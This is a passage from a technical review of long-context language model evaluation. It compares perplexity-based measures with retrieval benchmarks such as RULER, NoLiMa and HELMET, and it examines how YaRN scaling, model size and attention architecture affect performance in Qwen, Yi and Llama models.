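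The comparison between the two measures is weaker because the nine models come from different families and split text into tokens differently. A model with longer tokens has to predict more text at each step, which raises its perplexity per token regardless of its skill with long documents. This may explain some of the missing correlation, as Lu and colleagues' criticism of uncontrolled studies would suggest.

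LongPPL also depends heavily on how the key tokens are chosen. When each of the nine models selected its own, their scores were nearly the same, between 1.64 and 1.92. Removing the condition on predictability almost eliminated the correlation with benchmark scores. Weighting tokens in proportion to their gain, instead of choosing a fixed set, weakened the correlation with RULER to −0.17.

An intervention in training gives better evidence for the averaging explanation. The standard training loss averages over all tokens, as perplexity does. Fang and colleagues instead weighted each token by the ratio of its probability with the full context to its probability with the short one, up to a maximum of 5. For Llama 2 7B stretched with PI, this raised accuracy on LongEval's line task from 26% to 42% after 200 steps on the same books, but the RULER score barely changed, from 35.7% to 36.4%. With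 a RoPE base of 500,000 instead of PI, LongEval rose from 24% to 46% and RULER from 42.7% to 49.7%. The weighting helped the models look up a line in a long list, but its effect on RULER's wider range of tasks depended on the stretching method.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, agree that averaging is a problem and prove how serious it can be. Their proof covers transformers that copy strings of 0s and 1s using a class of position encodings that includes RoPE. If such a model copies one endless string correctly and with complete confidence at every length, it must copy other strings wrongly while its log-perplexity on them approaches zero. Google's Gemma 3 4B came close to this when they asked it to copy a row of 0s and the same row with a 1 at the end. As the rows grew longer, the model became less likely to produce the final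 1, yet its perplexities on the two rows moved closer together.

In their view, perplexity would be flawed even without averaging, because it mixes accuracy with confidence. A model that answers yes-or-no questions with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time has a perplexity of 1.65. A model that is 99% confident and right 88% of the time has a higher perplexity, 1.75, despite being more accurate, because perplexity penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Restricting the measure to key tokens, as LongPPL does, would not remove this problem.

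Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, tested whether steady perplexity requires access to distant text. They applied YaRN to a model without fine-tuning and gave it inputs of up to twice its original context length. As a baseline, they ran the unmodified model on the same inputs, cropped to the original length by removing the earlier text. Perplexity stayed steady for both on the longer inputs, but neither could retrieve a needle from far back in the text. The cropped baseline shows that perplexity can stay steady without any access to distant text.

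Hu and colleagues' small model, using dynamic YaRN without fine-tuning, could still retrieve hidden facts at twice its original context length, so YaRN does not always behave like cropping.

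## Harder tests, and whether length itself is to blame

RULER's questions about the magic number of a word repeat that word, so a model can find the needle by matching text. In *NOLIMA*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) measured what share of a question's words also appear in the passage that holds the answer. The share was 91% in the plain needle test, 57% in RULER's simple needle tasks, 81% in RULER's question answering and 7% in their own benchmark, NoLiMa.

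### Needles that share no words with the question

In one NoLiMa needle, a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires the knowledge that the opera house is in Dresden. In a harder, two-hop version, the question is who has been to the state of Saxony. Other needles rely on common sense, such as the fact that vegans don't eat fish.

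The haystack consists of short snippets from ten books. Modarressi and colleagues removed words that resembled the questions' keywords and passages that could support a wrong answer. When they placed each needle in snippets of about 250 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B answered 99.8% of the questions correctly, so the associations themselves are easy for a model of that size. There are 7,540 tests at each length, covering every combination of 58 question-needle pairs, 26 needle positions and five haystacks.

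RULER has one pass mark for all models, but NoLiMa sets the mark at 85% of each model's base score. To get the base score, Modarressi and colleagues test every question at 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens, keep the best of the three results for each question, and average them. Keeping the best result slightly raises the base score and therefore the pass mark.

| Model | Base score | Pass mark | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 32K | Effective length |
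|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 54.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 14.2 | 1K |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.5 | 80.3 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 71.2 | 62.7 | 43.2 | 2K |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.7 | 80.5 | 89.0 | 85.0 | 74.5 | 60.1 | 38.0 | 2K |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 82.7 | 94.2 | 87.4 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 42.7 | 2K |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 92.4 | 78.6 | 76.3 | 74.1 | 70.8 | 62.2 | 43.6 | <1K |
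| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 84.4 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 89.2 | 69.7 | 8K |

The four Llama models have YaRN-style scaling and a claimed length of 128,000 tokens, at least 64 times their effective length here. Most of the drop in their scores occurs at shorter lengths. Llama 3.1 70B falls 51 points between its base score and its score at 32,000 tokens, and 32 of those points are lost by 8,000 tokens, which is within the original context length of the Llama 3 models. Tokens in a text that short are no farther apart than those seen in pretraining, so unseen angles cannot explain this part of the drop. The slowed rotation still could, because Llama 3.1 applies its scaling to inputs of every length.

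Jamba 1.5 Mini makes that less likely to be the full explanation. It has no rotary embedding to stretch, since its state-space layers track word order, yet by 32,000 tokens it has lost about as much as Llama 3.1 70B.

The effective lengths are again sensitive to the pass mark. Llama 3.1 8B passes at 1,000 tokens by half a point. If the mark were half the base score, the 8B model's effective length would be 4,000 tokens and the 70B model's would be 16,000.

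### One model, several effective lengths

RULER and NoLiMa differ in both their tasks and their pass marks. To separate these effects, the table below also applies NoLiMa's 85% rule to the published RULER scores, using the score at 4,000 tokens as the base.

| Model | Claimed | RULER | RULER with the 85% rule | NoLiMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128K | 32K | 64K | 1K |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 64K | 64K | 2K |
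| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 256K | at least 128K | at least 128K | <1K |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M or more | >128K | >128K | 2K |

Changing the rule moves one model by one step. Changing the tasks divides the effective length of both Llama models by at least 32. Modarressi and colleagues also cite a result for Llama 3.1 70B on BABILong, a benchmark that scatters simple facts through the text of books. Its effective length there was 16,000 tokens. (They give 32,000 for RULER, but the published RULER scores put it at 64,000.)

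*HELMET* (2024) examines how well needle tests of any kind predict performance on practical work. The benchmark has seven categories: synthetic recall, question answering over retrieved passages, sorting passages by relevance, writing answers with citations, questions about long documents, summarisation, and learning a task from many examples in the prompt. Inputs run from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. A language model grades the summaries and the answers about long documents, because counting the words they share with a reference answer is unreliable for free text.

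Most models had perfect scores on the plain needle test, and those scores did not reliably predict performance on the application-like tasks. Question answering over retrieved passages was a better predictor, and *HELMET* recommends it for quick checks during development. Scores in different task categories also correlated weakly, so a model that handles long inputs well in one category may not do so in another. Even the recommended category contains verbal cues, though, because 69% of a question's words appear in the relevant passage by Modarressi and colleagues' measure.

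*100-LongBench* (2025) tests two models known to use YaRN, the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, whose developers extended their context length from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. It treats a model's average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens as the model's base ability, then measures the change in score relative to that base across five lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Base ability | Average, 8K–128K | Relative change |
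|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 36.4 | −17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.5 | 52.6 | −22.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.1 | 40.8 | −31.1% |

The Qwen models lose more, but Llama 3.1 also has a rescaled rotation, and Meta trained it at 128,000 tokens, so this does not compare stretched models with unstretched ones. The averages also include both lengths that Qwen2.5 could handle without YaRN and lengths that it could not. A loss concentrated at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens would suggest that the extension is responsible, but not if the loss were already visible at 16,000.

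### Distraction at a fixed length

A longer text contains more passages that resemble the answer, and this could lower scores under any position encoding. *UNREAL* (2026) tests the effect of content on NoLiMa by keeping the passage with the answer in the prompt and varying the text around it. Distractors that a retrieval system picked as relevant to the question lowered the score more than the same number of random passages, and the gap widened as the text grew longer. Modarressi and colleagues also found that accuracy fell severely when they inserted distractors that repeated words from the question.

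Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *One ruler to measure them all*, translated seven RULER-style tasks into 26 languages and tested models including Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. At 8,000 tokens, accuracy on the single-needle task was 11 percentage points higher in the five languages with the largest Wikipedias than in the five with the smallest, and at 128,000 tokens the gap was 34 points. Rescaling alone cannot produce this gap, because the inputs were matched by number of tokens and a given model therefore applied the same rotations in every language. Kim and colleagues suspect that the context-extension training contained too little text in the smaller languages.

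Changing the instructions can also lower scores. Kim and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to answer "none" if the text contained no such number. The needle was always there, but accuracy dropped sharply on long inputs, often because models replied that it was missing. A near-perfect needle score may therefore depend on a prompt that implies the needle is present.

### Filler with nothing in it

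In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems that models usually solve, split each into evidence and a question, and inserted filler between the two. The filler was nearly empty, so distractors and instructions could have little effect. Three of the four tasks came from standard tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval). In the fourth, variable summation, the model reads the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them.

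The first filler text came from Paul Graham's essays. In a separate run, Du and colleagues asked the models to recite the evidence and the question, and counted a recitation as correct only if every token matched. With 30,000-token inputs, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems correctly, as many as without filler, but its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2%.

"Perfect retrieval" here means that the model can recite the evidence when asked. It does not prove that the model retrieved the evidence while working on the answer, since Du and colleagues did not ask for a recitation in that run. When they had the model recite the evidence first and then answer from the recited text in a new, short prompt, most of the loss disappeared. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. Some of that gain is unrelated to length, because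 the same procedure raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without filler.

Replacing the essays with whitespace reduced the harm but did not remove it. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, Llama's accuracy on variable summation fell by 48% and Mistral's on GSM8K fell by 30%. In one example with 25,000 spaces, a model correctly calculated that x2 equals 100, then replied that it did not have the value of x2. Larger commercial models held up better. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored 100% on variable summation at every length, and Gemini's GSM8K score rose. However, a Claude model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. This is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its replies probably contained no valid choice.

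Du and colleagues then masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, with a gap in the position numbers between them. The table gives accuracy in percent by the number of masked tokens.

| Model | Task | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Variable summation | 97.0 | 86.0 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 86.1 | 84.4 | 82.8 | 81.8 | 66.5 |
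| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 62.8 | 51.5 | 46.9 | 47.3 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HumanEval | 57.3 | 51.8 | 35.3 | 40.8 | 7.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Variable summation | 66.0 | 61.0 | 55.0 | 47.0 | 32.0 |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 64.5 | 62.4 | 59.7 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 53.8 | 49.1 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 42.0 |
| Mistral 7B | HumanEval | 34.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 24.4 | 26.9 |

Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts performance, independently of retrieval and distraction. The masked test supports a more specific conclusion for models with RoPE, where attention scores depend on the tokens' content and the distances between them. Masking leaves no extra keys to take attention weight, and it doesn't change the content or the distances within the evidence and within the question. Only the angle between the question's queries and the evidence's keys changes, so the loss must come from how the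 model handles position, although the paper's title suggests the opposite.

Du and colleagues' results do not show that rescaling causes the loss, because Llama 3.1's scaling was on in every condition, including the one without filler. Llama also lost 11 points on two tasks with a gap of only 3,750 tokens, well within its original context length. Du and colleagues attribute the loss to a bias in the positions seen during training, where long distances are rare.

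Masking is also an unusual condition. At 30,000 tokens, Llama lost 50 points on HumanEval with masked filler but only 19.4 with whitespace, even though whitespace should be harder. This is possibly because ordinary filler tokens relay information from layer to layer, and masking removes every such step between the evidence and the question.

### Keeping the evidence close

In another version of the whitespace test, Du and colleagues put the spaces before the evidence and the question immediately after it, so the distance between evidence and question stayed the same as the input grew. Accuracy still dropped by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral at 30,000 tokens, so that distance cannot explain the drop. The remaining possible causes are the thousands of extra keys, each taking a little attention weight, and the growing distance to the first tokens of the text, which models use as attention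 sinks. Thirty thousand consecutive spaces are also unlike most training data.

Modarressi and colleagues ran a similar test with real prose, placing the needles within the last 2,000 tokens and lengthening the text before them. For the harder questions, accuracy depended more on the total length than on the needle's position. They explain this by saying that attention is less able to pick out the needle from a longer text when the needle shares no words with the question.

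So there are at least two kinds of loss, one that grows with the distance to the evidence and another that appears even when the evidence stays close. Rescaling could also contribute to the second kind, because it changes the scores of the distant filler that competes with the evidence. None of these filler experiments varied the rotation, so they don't show how much rescaling contributes.

### Turning the rescaling on and off

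The direct way to test whether rescaling harms performance would be to run the same model on the same text with and without it. This is easy within the original length, and Peng and colleagues did it with LLaMA 7B at 2,048 tokens, but it only measures the harm on short texts. Beyond the original length, the model without rescaling gets angles it wasn't trained on and breaks down, so the comparison shows the benefit of rescaling and can't be used to measure the harm. *HELMET*'s runs of Llama 3 with its original base and with a raised one have this limitation at lengths over 8,192 tokens. Measuring the harm there would require a second model, trained at the full length from the start on the same data and for the same number of tokens.

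A more practical option is to change only how the model assigns positions, without changing the weights or the text. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports NoLiMa scores for two Qwen models under several such methods. Ms-PoE compresses positions by a different ratio in each attention head. Self-Extend gives distant tokens coarser position numbers, and STRING replaces distances that were rare in training with more common ones. The paper's own method, QGPM, adjusts RoPE according to the question.

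| Positions | Qwen2.5-7B, 4K | Qwen2.5-7B, 32K | Qwen3-4B, 4K | Qwen3-4B, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 36.7 | 17.2 | 30.6 | 4.0 |
| Ms-PoE | 41.2 | 21.7 | 32.2 | 4.6 |
| Self-Extend | 36.2 | 22.8 | 30.7 | 8.0 |
| STRING | 38.0 | 26.7 | 35.6 | 7.9 |
| QGPM | 56.5 | 29.1 | 38.0 | 8.3 |

Qwen2.5's original length is 32,000 tokens, so these tests required no stretching, yet the unmodified model lost more than half its score between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. STRING barely changed the score at 4,000 tokens but raised it by 9.5 points at 32,000, recovering about half of the loss. At least that half seems to come from how the model treats distant positions. QGPM gained 20 points at 4,000 tokens and 12 at 32,000, so it mostly improved the model's general ability to find the needle and did little to reduce the loss at longer lengths.

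Ms-PoE is the most similar of these methods to PI because it also slows the rotation. It raised Qwen2.5's score by 4.5 points at both lengths, but on a question-answering task in the same experiments it lowered the score by 3.4 points at 4,000 tokens and 1.2 at 32,000. Slowing the rotation therefore did no more harm at the longer length on either task. However, Ms-PoE's usual compression is less than twofold, so this result may not apply to PI at s = 8.

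*Jet-Long* roughly indicates how much performance a better treatment of positions can recover at lengths that do require stretching. Its method needs no further training. It leaves the rotation unchanged for nearby tokens and groups the positions of distant ones. On Qwen3 base models at up to 128,000 tokens, it scored 4.8 points higher on RULER than the best competing method at 1.7B parameters, 2.2 points higher at 4B and 2.0 points higher at 8B. The weights and tasks were the same, so existing methods must lose at least that much through their handling of positions. *Jet-Long* does not address the spreading of attention over more keys, which it leaves to changes in architecture.

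## Qwen, Yi and Llama models: the effect of scale factor and model size

The filler experiments did not change the rotation, so they cannot show whether more stretching does more harm. *Beyond Needle(s) in the Embodied Haystack* (Kim and Ammanabrolu, 2026) tested this directly by varying only the scale factor, using one stretching method and one model. The model was LLaVA-OneVision 7B, which handles images and text and has Alibaba's Qwen2 as its language component.

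### One model at three scale factors

The haystack in this test is a record of hundreds of images from the point of view of a simulated agent moving through a house. The questions are about what the agent saw or did, such as where the dish sponge was before it went on the counter. The evidence is in a single step of the record for 829 questions and spread over several steps for 474.

Kim and Ammanabrolu present the results as grids of input length against depth, without averages. Position interpolation failed on every example. Dynamic scaling and LongRoPE, another stretching method, did poorly beyond 128,000 tokens. YaRN with a factor of 4 worked on inputs of up to 384,000 tokens. A factor of 8 did no better, and a factor of 16 helped slightly between 256,000 and 384,000 tokens but lowered accuracy below 64,000. Every method failed beyond 512,000 tokens.

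These limits only partly fit the theory of unseen angles. If the original length is the 32,000 tokens at which Alibaba trained Qwen2, factors of 4, 8 and 16 have nominal limits of about 128,000, 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. With a factor of 16, the model failed at the nominal limit, but with a factor of 4 it still worked at three times the limit. Guessing may account for some of this, since many questions need only a yes or no, or have few plausible answers. The questions are also hard for this model at any length. Given only the images with the evidence, it answered 71% of the questions correctly, but only 24% of those that required three or more images.

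In a second test, the model had to choose the agent's actions step by step. YaRN with a factor of 4 again did best among the stretching methods, and larger factors made little difference. Fine-tuning on longer records also helped considerably. A context of 130,000 tokens holds about 86 steps of a record, compared with 22 for 32,000 tokens. Adding YaRN at test time to a model fine-tuned with a scaled rotation did not improve results further, and sometimes worsened them below 300,000 tokens.

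### What a fixed factor does to a short prompt

The loss below 64,000 tokens is to be expected from fixed scaling, which changes the rotation even when the text fits the original window. Qwen3, a later Alibaba series, has a base of 1,000,000 and an original length of 32,768 tokens. With these values, YaRN leaves pairs 0 to 23 unchanged, slows pairs 40 to 63 by the full factor and blends the pairs in between. A larger factor slows the same pairs more.

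Between two tokens 1,000 positions apart, pair 40 turns by 10 degrees without YaRN, by 2.5 degrees with a scale factor of 4, and by 0.6 degrees with a scale factor of 16. YaRN's attention factor also multiplies every attention score by 1.30 at a scale factor of 4 and by 1.63 at 16. A short prompt needs neither change, and a model without further training has not learned to work with either. Performance on short inputs also worsened in LLaMA 7B, whose perplexity at 2,048 tokens rose with the scale factor.

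Alibaba leaves it to users to switch on YaRN in Qwen3. It recommends scaling when the input and output together significantly exceed 32,768 tokens, and gives a factor of 4 for a window of 131,072 tokens. It also warns that the well-known open-source programs for running the models use fixed scaling, which can lower performance on short texts.

### Larger factors with further training

Further training can outweigh the effect of the scale factor. Hsieh and colleagues ran RULER on three models that different developers had made from the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no chat training. For base models, they set the pass mark at 79.4%, the score of Llama 2 7B base at 4,000 tokens.

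| Model | Approximate factor | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together 7B (PI) | 8 | 84.6 | 78.7 | 68.3 | 57.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LongLoRA 7B | 25 | 81.9 | 80.4 | 75.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 0.0 |
| YaRN 7B | 32 | 77.3 | 67.5 | 59.0 | 47.3 | 38.6 | 13.9 |

The model with the highest scale factor did worst at every length up to 32,000 tokens, and did worse than the original Llama 2 even at 4,000. But LongLoRA, with a scale factor three times that of Together's model, did better than that model from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The three developers used different data and training methods, so the scale factor alone cannot explain their models' ranking.

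This YaRN model averaged 99.4% in Peng and colleagues' passkey tests at up to 128,000 tokens. With 500 examples per length, Hsieh and colleagues measured 99.2% at 64,000 tokens and 39.6% at 128,000. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the model apparently missed only one trial in all of Peng and colleagues' tests. The two tests use different prompt wording, and the longest RULER inputs may come closer to the edge of the window. Whatever the cause, the model was unreliable in the last part of its window even on the easiest kind of retrieval.

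LWM gives a cleaner comparison, since its developers trained several 7B models to lengths from 128,000 tokens to a million and raised the RoPE base as the length increased. Longer training lengths usually helped, but at 256,000 tokens the million-token model did worse than the one trained to 512,000. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that the million-token model had too little training to adapt to its new base. The 128,000-token model's score dropped abruptly at 256,000 tokens, twice its training length.

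Within the training length, scores fell by roughly the same number of points each time the input length doubled. The million-token chat model lost 17 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, or about 3.5 per doubling. A model's score can therefore decline steadily without the sudden failure that unseen rotation angles cause.

### Qwen models from 4 to 235 billion parameters

Alibaba has published RULER scores for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 in several sizes, using YaRN with a scale factor of 4. The Qwen3 scores in the table are for non-thinking mode, in which the models answer without first writing out their reasoning. The effective lengths use RULER's pass mark of 85.6%. The last column is the score at 128,000 tokens as a share of the score at 4,000.

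| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Effective length | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1 | 93.6 | 91.0 | 87.8 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 32K | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 96.0 | 91.8 | 91.2 | 82.1 | 77.4 | 32K | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.0 | 97.8 | 96.4 | 96.1 | 94.0 | 85.1 | 64K | 87% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 85.6 | 64K, level with the mark at 128K | 87% |
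| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 96.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 92.4 | 89.1 | 79.2 | 64K | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 97.7 | 97.2 | 96.4 | 95.1 | 93.3 | 90.6 | at least 128K | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.7 | 95.1 | 93.7 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 55.1 | 32K | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.7 | 96.8 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 86.7 | 78.1 | 64K | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.9 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 90.3 | 82.0 | 64K | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.7 | 97.2 | 97.7 | 96.5 | 93.0 | 88.4 | at least 128K | 90% |

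With the same scale factor, effective length ranges from 32,000 tokens in the smallest models to at least 128,000 in the largest. Greater size does not always help much, as the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen3 perform almost equally well. The two models with an A in their names are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters and scores between the ordinary 8B and 14B models at 128,000 tokens.

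A larger model can have a longer effective length because it starts from a higher score or because its score declines more slowly. In Qwen3, nearly all of the difference between model sizes comes from the rate of decline. The 4B and 235B models are 2.6 points apart at 4,000 tokens and 24.6 points apart at 128,000. If the 4B model started from the larger model's score but still kept 69% of it, it would score 68% at 128,000 tokens. Starting from its own score and keeping 93%, as the larger model does, would bring it to 88%, above the threshold for effective length.

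This separation is imperfect because RULER's tasks are easy at 4,000 tokens. Two models can both score above 95% at that length even if one is much more capable, and the difference may appear only when longer texts make the tasks harder. A slower decline could therefore partly reflect greater general ability. Alibaba also trained the smaller Qwen3 models partly on the outputs of larger ones, so the models differ in more than size.

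All six Qwen3 models lose more points per doubling of input length beyond 32,000 tokens than before it. The 8B model, for example, loses 5 points over the three doublings up to its native length and 14 over the next two. YaRN, which the model needs only for the longer inputs, may add to the decline. But Yi 34B, which its developers trained at 200,000 tokens, also declines faster beyond 32,000, losing 6 and 10 points over the same ranges. A model can therefore show this pattern without exceeding its training length.

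Training matters at least as much as size. Qwen2.5-72B scored 88.4% at 128,000 tokens, whereas Hsieh and colleagues measured 53.7% for Qwen2 72B, the previous generation at the same size. Different groups ran the two tests, but small differences in procedure can't explain a 35-point gap. Alibaba tested both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B itself, and the newer model scored 22 points higher.

Thinking mode, with up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning allowed, lowered the scores of all six Qwen3 models at 4,000 tokens by 2 to 4 points and reduced the effective lengths of the 4B and 8B models to 16,000 tokens. Only the 4B model improved at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Alibaba suggests that reasoning adds little to retrieval tasks and may interfere with them.

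### Yi and Llama 3.1

The Yi models are a fairer test of size because their developers trained the 6B, 9B and 34B versions to 200,000 tokens on the same mix of data. Hsieh and colleagues found that the 34B model had a much higher score than the 6B model at 4,000 tokens and a much smaller relative decline at longer lengths. None of these models had to exceed its training length, so size also helps models that don't depend on stretching at inference.

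Llama 3.1 is an exception to the pattern of larger models keeping more of their score at long lengths. The 70B model has an effective length of 64,000 tokens and the 8B model only 32,000. Both have the same training length and similar scores at 4,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens the 8B model scores 77.0%, which is 81% of its score at 4,000, and the 70B model scores 66.6%, which is 69%. With a pass mark of 75%, the 8B model would have the longer effective length, at 128,000 tokens compared with 64,000 for the 70B model.

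The scores by category explain the reversal. Each cell gives the 8B score followed by the 70B score.

| Category | 4K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (8 tasks) | 99.9 / 100.0 | 99.6 / 99.6 | 98.7 / 98.5 | 92.6 / 78.9 |
| Variable tracking (1 task) | 99.9 / 100.0 | 98.8 / 100.0 | 97.6 / 99.9 | 70.4 / 59.2 |
| Aggregation (2 tasks) | 97.0 / 99.9 | 54.1 / 97.1 | 43.5 / 66.3 | 36.2 / 39.8 |
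| Question answering (2 tasks) | 74.1 / 77.2 | 65.8 / 70.4 | 63.7 / 64.2 | 58.8 / 47.6 |

At 32,000 tokens, the 70B model leads by 7.4 points overall, and nearly nine tenths of that lead comes from the two aggregation tasks, in which models count words. At 64,000 tokens, only the 70B model passes, but both models score about 92% on the other eleven tasks. So the difference in effective length reflects an advantage in counting words. By 128,000 tokens, that advantage has almost disappeared, and the 70B model has fallen behind on the other eleven tasks.

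This collapse does not appear on the simplest test, the plain needle task, where both models still score 99.6% at 128,000 tokens. It also does not mean that the 8B model generally handles long texts better. On NoLiMa at 32,000 tokens, the 8B model kept 19% of its base score, the 70B model 46% and the 405B model 40%, so on that test the benefit of size stopped somewhere above 8B.

### Architecture before the extension

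Qwen, Yi and Llama also differ in the details of their attention layers, which developers settle before they train on long texts. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, tested how much these details matter. The team, led from the Allen Institute for AI, trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, called OlmPool. It pretrained each model on the same 140 billion tokens, then trained it on 10 billion tokens at a context length of 64,000 with a raised RoPE base.

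The models differ in four choices, all of which appear in at least one of the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families:

- QK norm rescales queries and keys to a standard size before the dot product, which makes training more stable. The team varied it together with the placement of other normalization steps.
- Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory.
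- Sliding windows restrict three of every four layers to the most recent 4,096 tokens.
- The pretraining length is 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.

The table compares six of the models, all with a pretraining length of 8,192. It shows their scores on RULER and on HELMET, excluding the HELMET tasks that need a language model as judge.

| Architecture | HELMET 8K | HELMET 32K | HELMET 64K | RULER 4K | RULER 32K | RULER 64K |
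|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with less key sharing | 60.8 | 56.4 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 67.7 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3 | 57.8 | 52.4 | 48.4 | 83.2 | 64.6 | 56.0 |
| Olmo 3 | 58.4 | 47.5 | 41.1 | 81.2 | 54.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3 | 56.9 | 46.9 | 40.5 | 83.9 | 62.9 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3 with sliding windows | 54.1 | 44.8 | 36.1 | 83.2 | 55.1 | 47.1 |
| Lowest-scoring model | 42.9 | 29.9 | 27.0 | 80.5 | 45.7 | 38.8 |

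On RULER, the lowest-scoring model starts less than 3 points behind the Llama 3 architecture and ends 17 points behind, so the choices affect the decline more than the starting score. The choices also compound, since sliding windows lower the HELMET score by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention and by an average of 9 points in models with it. The lowest-scoring model combines sliding windows, grouped-query attention and per-head QK norm. A count of how many of the four choices each model used accounted for 67% of the variation in HELMET scores at 32,000 tokens.

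Average scores on 16 standard short-text benchmarks before the extension accounted for only 17% of the variation in later HELMET scores. Training loss during the extension accounted for 6%, which is consistent with the other evidence that average prediction quality is a poor indicator of how well a model uses distant text.

OlmPool also contains a controlled comparison of scale factors, because every model had the same target length. Models pretrained at 4,096 tokens needed a factor of 16, and those pretrained at 8,192 needed a factor of 8. For the Llama 3 architecture with the same initial weights, HELMET scores with the higher factor were almost the same at 8,000 tokens, but 2.2 points lower at 32,000 and 6.3 points lower at 64,000. Pretraining length also differed, so the lower scores may come from having seen fewer long texts as well as from the larger change in rotation.

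Small differences in these results call for caution, because two models that differed only in their random initial weights scored 4.5 points apart on HELMET at 32,000 tokens. That is more than the average drop of 1 to 2 points that Bertsch and colleagues report for the shorter pretraining length, and far more than the difference between the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 architectures.

Longer training did not remove the larger differences between architectures. Bertsch and colleagues extended the context of three models with 1, 10 and 50 billion tokens, and the lowest-scoring architecture scored lower after 50 billion tokens than Llama 3's did after one billion. Fifty billion is a realistic amount, since *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on its released models, gives 50 billion tokens for extending the 7B model and 100 billion for the 32B.

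The ranking also held under YaRN. Bertsch and colleagues extended three architectures in two stages, with 5 billion tokens at a context length of 32,000 and another 5 billion at 64,000. They attribute all three architectures' lower scores, compared with the standard recipe, to the halved amount of training at 64,000, so this is not good evidence against YaRN itself.

Most published stretching methods were developed on Llama models, and Bertsch and colleagues conclude that Llama 3's architecture is unusually easy to extend. A recipe that works on Llama may need more effort on other models. Models with harder-to-extend architectures can still perform as well as Llama at long context. Qwen3-8B, using YaRN, scores 77.4% on RULER at 128,000 tokens, close to the 77.0% of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained at that length.

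### YaRN in the Qwen models of 2026

Alibaba still uses YaRN to advertise longer context windows, but the native windows have grown. NVIDIA's documentation for Qwen3.5-397B gives a native length of 262,144 tokens, extensible to 1,010,000 with YaRN. The scale factor is just under 4, about the same as for Qwen3, but the native window is eight times as long as Qwen3's. *Qwen3.8-27B*, the model card for a later, smaller model, gives the same native length and an extended length of one million tokens.

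YaRN can change much less in these models than in Llama 2. According to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, which carries earlier text forward in a compressed state instead of comparing queries with stored keys. In the remaining layers, RoPE rotates only 64 of the 256 coordinates in each head. YaRN can therefore affect at most 32 coordinate pairs per head, in 15 of the 60 layers.

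Those 15 layers have to do most of the exact lookup, and in each of them 32 query heads share just two sets of keys and values. No OlmPool model shares them this heavily, and among those models more sharing meant lower scores on long texts. However, the OlmPool models have no layers like Gated DeltaNet, so the same penalty may not apply here.

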